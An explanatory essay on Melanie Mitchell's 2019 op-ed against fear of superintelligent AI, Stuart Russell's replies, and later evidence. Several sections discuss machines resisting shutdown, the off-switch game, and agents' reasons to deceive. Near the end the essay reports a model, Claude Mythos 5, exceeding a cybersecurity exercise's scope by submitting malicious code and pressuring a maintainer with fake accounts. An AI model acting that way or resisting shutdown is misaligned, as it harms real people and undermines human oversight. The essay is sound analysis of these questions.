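# Melanie Mitchell's 2019 op-ed against fear of superintelligent AI, and the replies to it

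## What Russell argued and what Mitchell answered

On 31 October 2019 the *New York Times* published *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an opinion essay by the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She was answering Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who had warned earlier that month, in a book and in the same newspaper, that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity while carrying out a badly stated instruction. Mitchell replied that the warning rests on a mistaken idea of intelligence. She argued that no machine could have general intelligence, the ability to handle the full range of tasks and situations that people do, without also having common sense, values and social judgment, which would temper whatever it set out to do. The two disagree chiefly about what intelligence is, and when machines might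 have it matters less to either argument.

### Russell's case

Russell and Peter Norvig wrote one of the main AI textbooks. Its first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section headed "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell had come to think the question might be the most important one facing humanity.

Russell (2019) begins his answer in *Human Compatible* by defining people as intelligent to the extent that one can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. AI researchers, he writes, have defined machine intelligence in the same way from the start. Under this definition, perceiving, learning and inventing matter because they help an agent act successfully, and even a bacterium that swims towards glucose has a little intelligence. The definition covers what one may call instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve one's goals, whether or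 not those goals are good.

Machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers build machines that optimise and give them fixed objectives. Russell calls this the "standard model" and also finds it outside AI, in control engineering, which minimises a cost function, and in statistics, which minimises prediction error. The mathematician Norbert Wiener recognised this model's weakness in 1960, soon after seeing a checkers program learn to play far better than its creator. He warned that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with to achieve their purposes, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire.

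Russell thinks nobody can be sure that a machine's objectives match what its makers or users want, because nobody can write down human purposes completely and correctly. A machine whose objectives differ from what they want is now called misaligned. Russell calls the difficulty the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then starved. In several of his examples, the instruction leaves out something people care about, and the machine pushes that thing to an extreme. A superintelligent system told to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible induces tumours in every living person so that it can run its drug trials at once. Another, told to reverse the acidification of the oceans, finds a catalyst that does so but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

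In his *New York Times* op-ed of 8 October 2019, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system with the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and asked what would happen if it "believes the solution is to reduce the human population to zero". Mitchell would later quote this example. Russell argued more generally that if we put the wrong objective into a machine more intelligent than us, "we lose".

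Russell's book grants that engineers can fix a self-driving car's objective after it makes mistakes. A car told to reach the airport as fast as possible will speed. If they add a speed limit, it will swerve through traffic, but with enough further conditions it will drive roughly as a skilled person does. Engineers can find many of these faults in simulators and on test roads, but they cannot test a system that acts on the whole planet this way. Nor can its makers count on switching it off. A machine told to fetch coffee will fail if somebody turns it off on the way, or as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Keeping itself running therefore becomes part of the job, even if the machine has no survival instinct.

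Much of the vocabulary here comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Mitchell later quoted this definition. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom meant roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He noted that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that how hard it would be to build a machine with a given goal is a separate matter.

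In the same paper, Bostrom set out instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals unchanged. Russell's coffee machine illustrates this claim, and he adds money and computing power to these means.

Russell illustrated the orthogonality thesis with a self-driving car in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book. Making the car a better driver does not lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. He added that the thesis is "just a given" for engineers who work within the standard model.

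Russell wanted AI researchers to replace the standard model with machines that are guided only by our objectives and remain uncertain what those objectives are. He argued that such machines would ask permission, accept correction and let people switch them off.

### The op-ed

Mitchell came to the subject from the study of analogy and complex systems. According to her *Curriculum Vita*, she earned her doctorate at the University of Michigan in 1990 under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Her dissertation described Copycat, a computer model of how people make analogies. In 2019 she was a professor at Portland State University, and she has since moved to the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. She works there on conceptual abstraction, analogy-making and visual recognition in AI systems, according to the institute's *Melanie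 Mitchell* page. She adapted part of the op-ed from her October 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*.

Mitchell opens with Isaac Asimov's science-fiction robots, which misconstrue the laws meant to govern them. She sees the same fear in current talk of superhuman AI, which she thinks suffers from "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence". She then quotes Russell's climate example and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and reports their argument that even a small probability of such a large and dangerous event would justify preparing for it now.

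Mitchell then sketches what these writers, whom she nicknames the "superintelligentsia", expect to happen. A machine reaches general human intelligence and soon passes it. It reads every existing book and uses its powers of logic to make discoveries that increase those powers further. They imagine a kind of "pure" intelligence, without the slowness, emotion, bias or need for sleep that hold people back.

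Mitchell finds this picture of superintelligence incoherent. The imagined machine has all the generality and flexibility of a human mind and keeps the speed, precision and programmability of a computer. It surpasses every person in "general wisdom and social skills", yet in the climate example it lacks humanlike common sense. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of things and people, and the ability to use it, that lets a person see what an instruction does and does not mean. Mitchell has found a real tension in the argument, because it is odd to credit a system with more wisdom than any human and then suppose it would solve climate change by killing everyone.

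The strain is greatest under Bostrom's 1998 wording. In 2012 he used "intelligence" in a narrower sense, and Russell's definition requires only success in reaching objectives, not wisdom. On that definition, a machine could predict exactly how people would object and still have no objective that led it to take their objections into account. Russell had already given this answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in the book that Mitchell was criticising. His op-ed, which described a machine that "believes" extermination to be the solution, did less to prevent Mitchell's reading.

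Mitchell writes that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" whose emotions, desires and strong sense of selfhood and autonomy can't easily be separated out. If people ever create a generally intelligent machine, she argues, its objectives will likewise not be easy to insert or align. They will develop along with its other qualities because the machine will be embedded in human society and culture. Common sense, values and social judgment will temper how it pursues them, since without these, she says, "general intelligence cannot exist".

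Mitchell also suggests that the supposed defects of human thought may be part of what makes it general. She writes that our intelligence evolved in large part to let us function as a social group, and that emotions and "irrational" biases may be what keeps us from being "narrow savants". She says she "can't prove it", but she believes that general intelligence is impossible without these apparent shortcomings, both in people and in machines that operate in the human world.

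Mitchell's longest illustration comes from her old supervisor, Hofstadter. In 1979 he asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered, "perhaps not". Human neurons constantly do complex calculations, but nobody can use them directly to add up a grocery bill, because the conscious mind has no access to them. Hofstadter thought this lucky, since such access would leave us "addle-brained". Mitchell infers that a thinking computer would likewise have no access to its own fast circuits. This is a good argument against the idea that a mind running on a computer automatically gets a computer's precision. It has less force against superintelligence as such, since a person who cannot add with their neurons can use a calculator, and presumably the machine could too. The example also has no bearing on what goals such a machine would have.

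Mitchell ends by granting that speculation about aligning an imagined superintelligence is harmless. But she argues that until people understand intelligence better, such speculation belongs to science fiction and cannot serve as a basis for real-world AI policy.

### The argument in premises

Mitchell did not lay her reasoning out in steps, and she left the reader to draw its conclusion about the climate machine. Put in order, it runs:

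1. Human intelligence is an integrated system, and one cannot easily separate its emotions, desires and selfhood from the rest.
2. The same will hold of any machine with general intelligence.
3. The objectives of such a machine will therefore develop through its life in human society; nobody will simply insert them.
4. General intelligence requires common sense and values, and these will temper how the machine pursues its objectives.

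So a superintelligent machine that wipes out humanity in pursuit of a badly stated goal cannot arise as Russell describes it.

Mitchell's argument depends on the claim that general intelligence cannot be separated from emotions, values, common sense and social life (the inseparability claim). Her evidence is human intelligence, the only general intelligence anyone had seen. Premise 2 extends the claim from humans to machines, a step she says she cannot prove.

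Premise 3 brings Mitchell closer to Russell than the tone of her essay suggests. Both reject the plan of writing down a fixed objective and loading it into a very intelligent machine. Russell thinks the plan is dangerous, and Mitchell thinks it would not work with a generally intelligent machine. Premise 3 alone is not reassuring, because if a machine's objectives develop by themselves and resist alignment, its makers have lost control of them. All the reassurance comes from premise 4, but "temper" is a modest word, and plenty of people with common sense and sound social judgment have still pursued ruinous aims.

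Mitchell also makes claims that don't depend on this chain of argument. She writes that superintelligence without humanlike limits "may be a myth". If so, there is a limit to how far a machine could surpass us, whatever its goals. She also says, in a parenthesis and without argument, that generally intelligent AI will take "many decades, if not centuries". Russell had tried in the book to make a case that didn't depend on any such date. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could tell in advance how long a solution would take.

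Mitchell also claims that speculation of this kind cannot be a basis for policy, but this fits poorly with her admission that she cannot prove her objection to Russell. That leaves some probability that he is right, and the case for early preparation, which she reports near the start and does not return to, needs only a small one.

Other critics shared Mitchell's suspicion of Russell's definition of intelligence. In early October 2019, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London, had complained in his *Nature* review of *Human Compatible* that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality. He saw little intelligence in Russell's hypothetical machines that spread tumours or asphyxiate humanity. Leslie thought the real control problem lay with the people who build increasingly autonomous systems under that definition.

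Readers who know the wider debate may attribute things to Mitchell's essay that are not in it. She does not mention paperclips; the machine that turns everything into them is Bostrom's example, which Russell borrowed. She does not use the word "orthogonality" either, although her inseparability claim clearly bears on that thesis. Nor does she call thinking machines impossible, and she ends by hoping that "our future thinking computers" will come to understand thought along with us. Her argument in the op-ed rests mainly on emotion, selfhood and social life, and she says almost nothing about the body. She argued at more length, and from the body as well, in a 2021 paper.

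## Whether general intelligence needs emotions, a body and a social life

### Whether a thinking computer will add fast

The op-ed gives one worked example of a human limit that a machine might share. It cites Hofstadter's suggestion that a thinking computer couldn't add directly with its fast circuits, just as people can't add directly with their neurons. Hofstadter placed a person's concepts and sense of "I" at what he called the symbol level, above the neurons. Someone who adds at that level needs an idea of number and a procedure for carrying digits, and fast neurons don't speed up that procedure.

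Early language models fit this description well. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word of a text, and it performs billions of rapid multiplications to produce each word. Yet Harris (2021) remarked in *Existential risk from AI*, a podcast interview with Mitchell, that OpenAI's GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but failed with longer ones.

Developers have since found a way round this limit. A current model can write a few lines of code, have an ordinary computer run them, and take the answer back as text. The model still has no access to its own circuits, so Hofstadter was right about how such a machine would be built. But the whole process can take a fraction of a second, far less time than a person needs with a calculator. Mitchell had objected to the assumption that a general intelligence could "seamlessly" keep a computer's speed and precision. The process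 is not seamless, since the model must recognise that a problem needs exact calculation and then set it up correctly, and it can fail at either step. This is a modest drawback, though, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't exclude it.

Hofstadter also predicted, on the same list, that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence and a temperament to match, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, judged this "thoroughly disproved" by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could not answer "What is checkmate?" Davis still thought Hofstadter was right at a deeper level, because Garry Kasparov had just beaten Deep Blue by stepping back from the game and working out where the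 machine was weak. Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997.

Hofstadter had tied skill at chess to a whole personality, and engineers then built machines that had only the skill. That is a reason to be wary of Mitchell's claim that general intelligence cannot be separated from emotions, a body and a social life. It does not refute her, because she counts chess as a narrow skill and makes the claim only about general intelligence.

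### The evidence from the body

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Mitchell gave the claim the scientific support that the op-ed had lacked. She described four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI, including the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. She traced this belief to mid-twentieth-century psychology, which treated the mind as an information processor and the body as its means of input and output. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system", something much like a digital computer, has everything that general intelligent action requires. Later researchers replaced the symbols with neural networks but still left out the body, and Mitchell compared these networks to a brain in a vat. She also objected that the body was missing from one philosopher's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough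 to match the human brain, given the right software.

Mitchell counters this with embodied cognition, the research programme holding that thought depends on the body, perception, action and emotion. Neuroscientists have found rich connections between the brain structures that control thinking and those that control sensing and movement, and their work suggests that abstract thinking uses neural "maps" based on the body. Psychologists and linguists argue that many, perhaps all, abstract concepts are based on physical ones, which is why people speak of grasping an idea or falling behind with work. As in the op-ed, Mitchell argues that thought also depends on emotions and social biases, and she concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can be separated from them.

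All of this evidence comes from human beings, and it doesn't show that every general intelligence must be built the same way. Brains controlled bodies long before any could do algebra, and evolution makes new abilities out of old parts, so we should expect human thought to rely on the machinery of movement and perception, whether or not all thought needs a body. Psychologists have found no case of pure rationality, but they have studied only humans and other animals. Mitchell is more careful in the paper than in the op-ed, writing that it is "not at all clear that these attributes can be separated". That is a reason to doubt Bostrom and Russell, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

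Mitchell came closer to filling the gap in a talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the talk, in which she added a fifth fallacy, the belief that one can describe intelligence "purely", without the limits, biases and goals of any particular agent. Human learning depends on curiosity, on habits such as watching where other people look, and on aims such as cooperation and imitation. Mitchell thought these might be "convergent design features", which any generally intelligent system would need to some degree, and that it was too hasty to dismiss them as quirks of human design.

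This is her best reply, because it offers a reason why machines might end up resembling us, but it has to be argued separately for each feature. Curiosity is a good candidate for a feature they would share. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told the same workshop about a trade-off, well known in machine learning, between using a strategy that already works and exploring for a better one. Watching other people's eyes looks much more like a habit of social animals that have eyes. Some convergent features would also not be reassuring. According to Millhouse and colleagues, the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued at the workshop that agents have convergent reasons to deceive and to secure their own autonomy.

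In her talk, Mitchell also tentatively described intelligence as involving a model of oneself and one's surroundings that generates predictions, and the ability to apply lessons from one situation to another. She tied it closely to the power to affect the world, either by moving objects or by changing what others think. On this account, a machine that only converses might be intelligent without a body, because it can change what people think.

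### Growing up in a culture

In her interview with Harris, published in April 2021, Mitchell emphasized society more than the body. She repeated that human intelligence evolved largely for social life, where it helps to predict what others will do and understand why. People want machines to drive, clean houses and even fight wars, all of which involve understanding people. To understand people, she said, machines would have to "grow up like our children" in a culture, with some autonomy, and would absorb their own values and objectives along the way. She was willing to "wager" that nothing could reach human intelligence any other way.

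Unlike the findings about the brain, this argument applies to machines, because it is based on the work we want them to do. It covers only machines that have to deal with people, and a system that proves theorems may not need to. It covers Russell's climate machine, which could hardly change the whole world's emissions without anticipating how people would react. But Mitchell has to show both that such a machine must understand people and that it can learn to do so only by growing up among them. Her evidence for the second claim is mainly that children learn this way.

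Language models are the obvious test because they have no body or childhood and learn from the written record of human culture. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the transcript of a 2025 conversation with Narayanan at Princeton, Mitchell said that ChatGPT had reportedly been trained on 5,000 times more words than a ten-year-old child has encountered, which she found "deeply un-human".

The comparison could count for or against Mitchell's argument. These models learned whatever they understand about people without an upbringing. But they learned it from human culture, and the op-ed had said that a machine's objectives would develop from its being "embedded in human society and culture". Most likely, a body and a childhood are a very efficient way to acquire common sense, but a machine can also acquire much of it, much less efficiently, from an enormous quantity of text.

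Language models' dependence on human writing also makes it hard to test Mitchell's suggestion that biases are part of general intelligence. If machines built on quite different principles had the same biases as people, that would suggest that any intelligent system needs them. A language model with human biases would be weaker evidence, because it may have learned them from its training text.

### What machines without bodies can do

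Mitchell told Harris that GPT-3 had no rich internal model of the world and produced nonsense "that no child would ever say". She did not believe larger networks and more data would turn it into a general intelligence. Companies later built much larger models and trained them in new ways.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions the proof alongside a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university students.

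Mitchell can fairly reply that this fits her view. In her 2021 paper, she lists complex mathematical problems among the things that had proved relatively easy for machines, while making sense of an ordinary scene remained hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. But the proof counts against her suggestion that superintelligence without humanlike limits may be a myth. A model that needs no sleep helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, so some of the human shortcomings she listed can evidently be removed without losing the ability to do original work. Current models still do not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires much more than mathematics.

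AI models fall short partly on tasks that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions on topics such as simple arithmetic, following instructions and looking at pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers built a family only around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be.

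Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They also measured consistency, counting a family of question variants as solved only if the model was consistently right across all the variants and repeated tries. The five averaged 85.8% on that measure, although each could solve every family at least some of the time.

A system that gets 97% of such questions right has a good deal of what most people would call common sense, even though only 16 of the 544 questions are classed as common sense and everyday physics. The drop in consistency supports Mitchell's separate point, which she had made to Harris, that an occasional display of reasoning might be enough for a commercial product but that general intelligence "has to be more robust".

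Vision is the models' clearest weakness. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses. The gap between people and models is widest in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include scanning an image to count shapes or regions. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three human participants averaged 96.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

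A supporter of embodied cognition would expect roughly these failures. People look at a scene actively, moving their eyes and going back to check, whereas Mitchell had complained that neural networks take in data passively. But embodied cognition also holds that abstract thought is built on perception and action. If that were true of every mind, a machine that struggles to count shapes should fail at advanced mathematics, but language models are very good at it.

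A defender could answer that the models get their concepts from the people who wrote the training text, who had bodies. That may well be right, but it would mean that a machine can benefit from human bodies without having one, whereas Mitchell's argument requires the machine itself to develop much as we do.

### Timescales and what Mitchell thinks now

In 2019 Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI was "many decades, if not centuries" away, which was later than most of her colleagues expected. In surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, which Mitchell cites in her 2021 paper, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060. She also quotes a 2008 prediction by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, that machines would pass human level in the mid-2020s. His date looks too early if human level means doing everything that people can do, given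 how poorly models see. But after the results of 2026, "centuries" is very hard to defend, and "many decades" needs a better argument than the one in her op-ed.

Mitchell said she would be very surprised if a machine passed a demanding Turing test, and that it would "move the needle" on whether she thought the machine had some general intelligence. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mitchell had in mind the version that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor agreed for a bet, with expert judges and hours of questioning. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass by 2029, about three years from now, and Kapor bet against it. Mitchell thought much less of short versions, which she told Harris mostly reveal "the gullibility of humans", since even ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, had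 fooled people. In either version the judges see only text, so a machine could pass without a body. Mitchell is therefore prepared to accept evidence of general intelligence that has nothing to do with embodiment.

In remarks quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said he "would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of" a network whose signals travel in only one direction. The signals do travel one way while a model produces a single word, but each word then becomes part of the input for the next, so the system has a kind of loop.

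Mitchell remains sceptical, though she is not dogmatic. In her conversation with Narayanan, she said that AI systems lack metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking that helps a person judge how sure to be. She said they also lack memories of their own experiences, unless they have access to a lasting record. She thought that people who predict rapid change, such as Bill Gates and Sam Altman, often fail to appreciate the "messy, context-dependent, embodied ways" in which humans think. But she doubted that it even makes sense to ask whether the machines are "really thinking", and said she didn't know at what point a system crosses the line into actual understanding.

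She also acknowledged that her examples date quickly. She had shown the Princeton audience that ChatGPT could not draw a room without an elephant in it, because the chatbot passed the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. When Narayanan pointed out that Google and OpenAI had just released models that generate images themselves and seemed not to have the problem, Mitchell replied that she now had to update her talk "every three days".

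Recently, Mitchell has been concerned in large part with how to test AI. She told Narayanan that passing a bar exam doesn't mean a system can do the other things we would expect of a person who passed it. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, Riley (2026) reports that he and Mitchell now have mixed feelings about an AI test they both used to like. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she discussed better ways to measure machine cognition and why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do.

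Mitchell may well be right that these systems don't think as humans do, but that is hard to reconcile with the op-ed's claim that a generally intelligent machine would have to resemble us. The more machines can do without thinking like people, the less reason there is to expect general intelligence to include human emotions and values. She can still argue that today's systems are not generally intelligent, and their failures with simple pictures partly support this.

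## Whether a machine that understands us would do what we mean

### Knowing, judging and being moved

Mitchell's reassurance depends on common sense and values tempering what a generally intelligent machine does. Those words cover three different abilities: knowing what people want, judging an act to be wrong, and being moved by that judgment to give up a plan. People can have the first two without the third. A successful fraudster understands what his victims want and what they would object to, and he may well agree that fraud is wrong, but he takes their money anyway.

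Mitchell tends to argue that the machine would know what people value and then conclude that this knowledge would motivate it. She complained to Harris in 2021 that Russell's climate machine "wouldn't have any sense that human life is valuable to humans". But a machine could know that humans value human life, and even use that fact to predict how hard people would fight back, without itself valuing human life.

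The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, finds the same ambiguity in the phrase "common sense". It covers both facts, such as mice being smaller than elephants, and norms, such as not murdering a friend and taking his things. He writes that high-functioning sociopaths are good with the facts and know the norms, but the norms do not motivate them. He expects AI to be the same unless researchers make a specific effort, with new technical ideas, to prevent it.

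Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive not to do it. Even if they are right, this does little to support Mitchell's argument. A machine could know what people call wrong without judging it wrong itself, and even if it did, a stronger motive could outweigh its motive not to act.

### Russell's reply in 2021

Russell debated Mitchell in February 2021 on the podcast of the Munk Debates, a Canadian debate series. He defended a motion that called the pursuit of "true AI" one of today's great existential risks, according to his research centre's announcement, *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). Two written summaries record the main arguments. One is *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* (2021), by the independent researcher Alex Flint. The other is by the Computing Community Consortium, an American computing body on whose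 council Mitchell sat.

Mitchell put the op-ed's argument more sharply when, according to Flint, she said that a machine with true intelligence would understand what people meant even if their instructions were incomplete. A machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to carry out some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman.

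Russell replied that powerful systems could plausibly pursue goals that are good or bad for people. He added that it looks very hard to capture what people mean by "good" in one objective fixed in advance. The Computing Community Consortium reports that his example was a system built to maximise clicks on a web page, with an objective that leaves out the rest of the world.

Mitchell can agree that written objectives are always incomplete and still say that an intelligent machine would fill the gaps, as a sensible employee does. To answer her, Russell also has to argue that a machine able to fill the gaps might have no reason to do so.

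A comment beneath Flint's post explains how that could happen. The commenter accepted that a generally capable AI would have a good chance of distinguishing what we mean from what we say in the instructions we give it after training. But by then, training has shaped the system's goals. Mitchell seemed to assume that the system would look for similar mistakes in those goals and correct them, but it might not. A grown child may likewise find that their wishes differ from the ones their parents hoped to instil, and keep their own.

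### Whether they disagreed about more than a word

Flint thought Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant the capacity to influence the future flexibly toward many possible goals, while Mitchell meant a kind of "friendly aliveness", close to what Flint would call aligned superintelligence. Flint normally uses the word as Russell does, but he allowed that Mitchell's use might be nearer to ordinary English, because one might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it rigidly pursued a short-sighted goal, however powerful and effective it was.

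He concluded that they did not really disagree about powerful autonomous systems or their dangers. He thought they should have debated whether a system that is intelligent in Russell's sense but not in Mitchell's would threaten humanity.

Without the word "superintelligent", Russell's claim would be that people could build a machine that is able to reshape the world but does not care what they want. If Mitchell objects only to calling this machine superintelligent, she has conceded his point, since it is just as dangerous under another name. Her remark about the machine that burns up the universe suggests that this may be her only objection.

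But Mitchell's hypothesis that a machine must grow up in human society and absorb values there is a claim about what engineers can build, and it contradicts Russell's view however the terms are defined. Flint's diagnosis fits much of the podcast, but a dispute remains about whether a machine could learn to act effectively in the human world without also coming to care about people.

### Clever people and unforeseen harm

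Harris put two kinds of counterexample to Mitchell in the interview he published that April. One was clever people who do great harm, such as Hitler and sociopaths in general. Mitchell did not think this was a valid point. She said sociopaths are not without emotions or social life, and grew up as other people do, but with "some kind of deficit". She added that they can function very well in society and be fairly intelligent, but "can also cause great damage".

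Her answer is consistent with the claim that intelligence comes with emotions and a social life, since sociopaths have both, but it weakens the claim that these would make a machine safe. If a person can grow up in a human culture, acquire common sense and still do great damage, a machine with a similar upbringing might too. Harris asked whether a superintelligent system could pose an existential risk because somebody had raised it badly. "It's possible," Mitchell replied, though she saw it as "a very distant kind of risk" and thought near-term problems deserved the attention.

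Harris also suggested that she had read Russell's climate example too literally. The worry, as he understood it, was less that a machine would choose something as obvious as killing everyone than that it would find a convoluted solution whose dangers nobody had thought of. Mitchell said she had not seen that subtlety in Russell's arguments, but she called it "a good counter-argument to what I'm saying". (The catalyst in Russell's book that uses up the atmosphere's oxygen is close to such a case.)

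She then gave Bitcoin as an example of her own. Its creators were brilliant people who wanted to decentralise currency and increase freedom and privacy, but she doubted that they had foreseen the environmental harm caused by the computing it requires. She accepted that a machine could also find a solution with unintended side effects, and said that machines already did, as in stock market flash crashes.

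This concession matters because a machine could know what people want, care about it and still cause a disaster by failing to predict a consequence of its actions. More intelligence should help by improving prediction, but a more capable machine can also take actions with larger and less familiar effects.

### A machine that is unsure what we want

Russell does not expect machines to acquire the right motives just by becoming intelligent, so he proposes to build them in. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) develops his book's idea of machines that pursue our objectives but are uncertain what they are. Such machines can learn our objectives from our choices, commands and permissions, from what we leave undone, and from the artefacts and social structures we have made.

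The formal version is called an assistance game. In its simplest form, it has two players, a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome, but the robot's job is to maximise it. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and revises those probabilities as the two interact.

One result concerns the off switch. Suppose a robot is considering an act that is equally likely to be worth +40 or −60 to a human, and the human knows which. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

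| The robot's choice | If the act is worth +40 | If the act is worth −60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +40 | −60 | −10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +40 | 0 | +20 |

Letting the human decide is best because the human stops the act only when it would do harm. More generally, if *u* is what the act is worth to the human, letting the human decide is worth the average of max(*u*, 0). That is never less than the average of *u*, which the robot gets by acting, or 0, which it gets by switching itself off. A robot that is certain the act is worth +40 expects 40 whether it asks or not, so it gains nothing by letting the human decide.

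The example assumes that the human never errs. If the human errs with probability *p*, asking is worth 20 − 50*p*, and once *p* is above 40% the robot does better to switch itself off. The robot's confidence also matters. If it is 90% sure that the act is worth +40, it expects 30 from acting and 36 from asking an infallible human, but if the human errs more than one time in seven, it does better to act without asking. A robot that has learned a lot about people, including how often they make mistakes, may therefore have less reason to defer to them.

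Russell counts human irrationality among the open research problems. A machine that assumed that chess players are perfectly rational might conclude that the loser had wanted to lose. People's preferences also conflict and change over time, and a machine might gradually mould them to be easier to satisfy.

Much of this agrees with Mitchell's doubts about fixed goals. Both she and Russell think a machine would have to learn from human life what people value, because nobody could write it all down beforehand. Russell suspects that people acquire some of their own preferences similarly, by absorbing the ones that explain how those around them behave.

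Mitchell and Russell disagree about how learning human values would affect the machine. Mitchell told Harris that Russell imagined a "strangely passive programmable system" that would be superintelligent and yet absorb our values. Her model was the raising of children, who she said have autonomy and are not "just waiting to imitate us". Russell would see that autonomy as a hazard. His robot learns about human preferences and is supposed to have no goal except satisfying them, whereas a child who learns what its parents want also develops goals of its own.

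Mitchell has found a gap in the proposal. The off-switch result applies to a robot that already aims at what is good for the human, and it does not show how to give a machine that aim. Mitchell's alternative has the same gap, because raising a child does not guarantee what the child will aim at.

### What one current system did

Companies build today's leading models by training large neural networks on human writing, and then on examples and feedback meant to teach good conduct. They do not design the models as players in an assistance game. The models learn a lot about what people want and what people think is wrong, so researchers can check whether the models act on that knowledge.

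In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

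In the most severe case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran the model in simulated copies of the original evaluation and compared its actions with its answers to questions about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. AISI treats the incident as partly a failure of alignment, which it defines as including keeping to the limits a model has been given.

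While working on the task, the model frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it believed that, it lacked the relevant knowledge when it acted, and the case provides little evidence about its motives. But Järviniemi and colleagues judged its justifications for this conclusion invalid, and its answers to direct questions show that it could reach the correct conclusion from the same situation.

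The more natural reading is that the model had the knowledge but did not act on it. This is a problem for the view that understanding people brings good behaviour with it. Mitchell could answer that Mythos 5 is not generally intelligent, and that a mind whose moral answers have so little connection with its actions is not the "strongly integrated system" she described in the op-ed. That answer would preserve her definition, but the model was still able to plan and attempt an attack on a stranger. She told Harris that a much greater threat than superintelligence was giving autonomy to machines "that are not intelligent at all".

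### The 2023 debate

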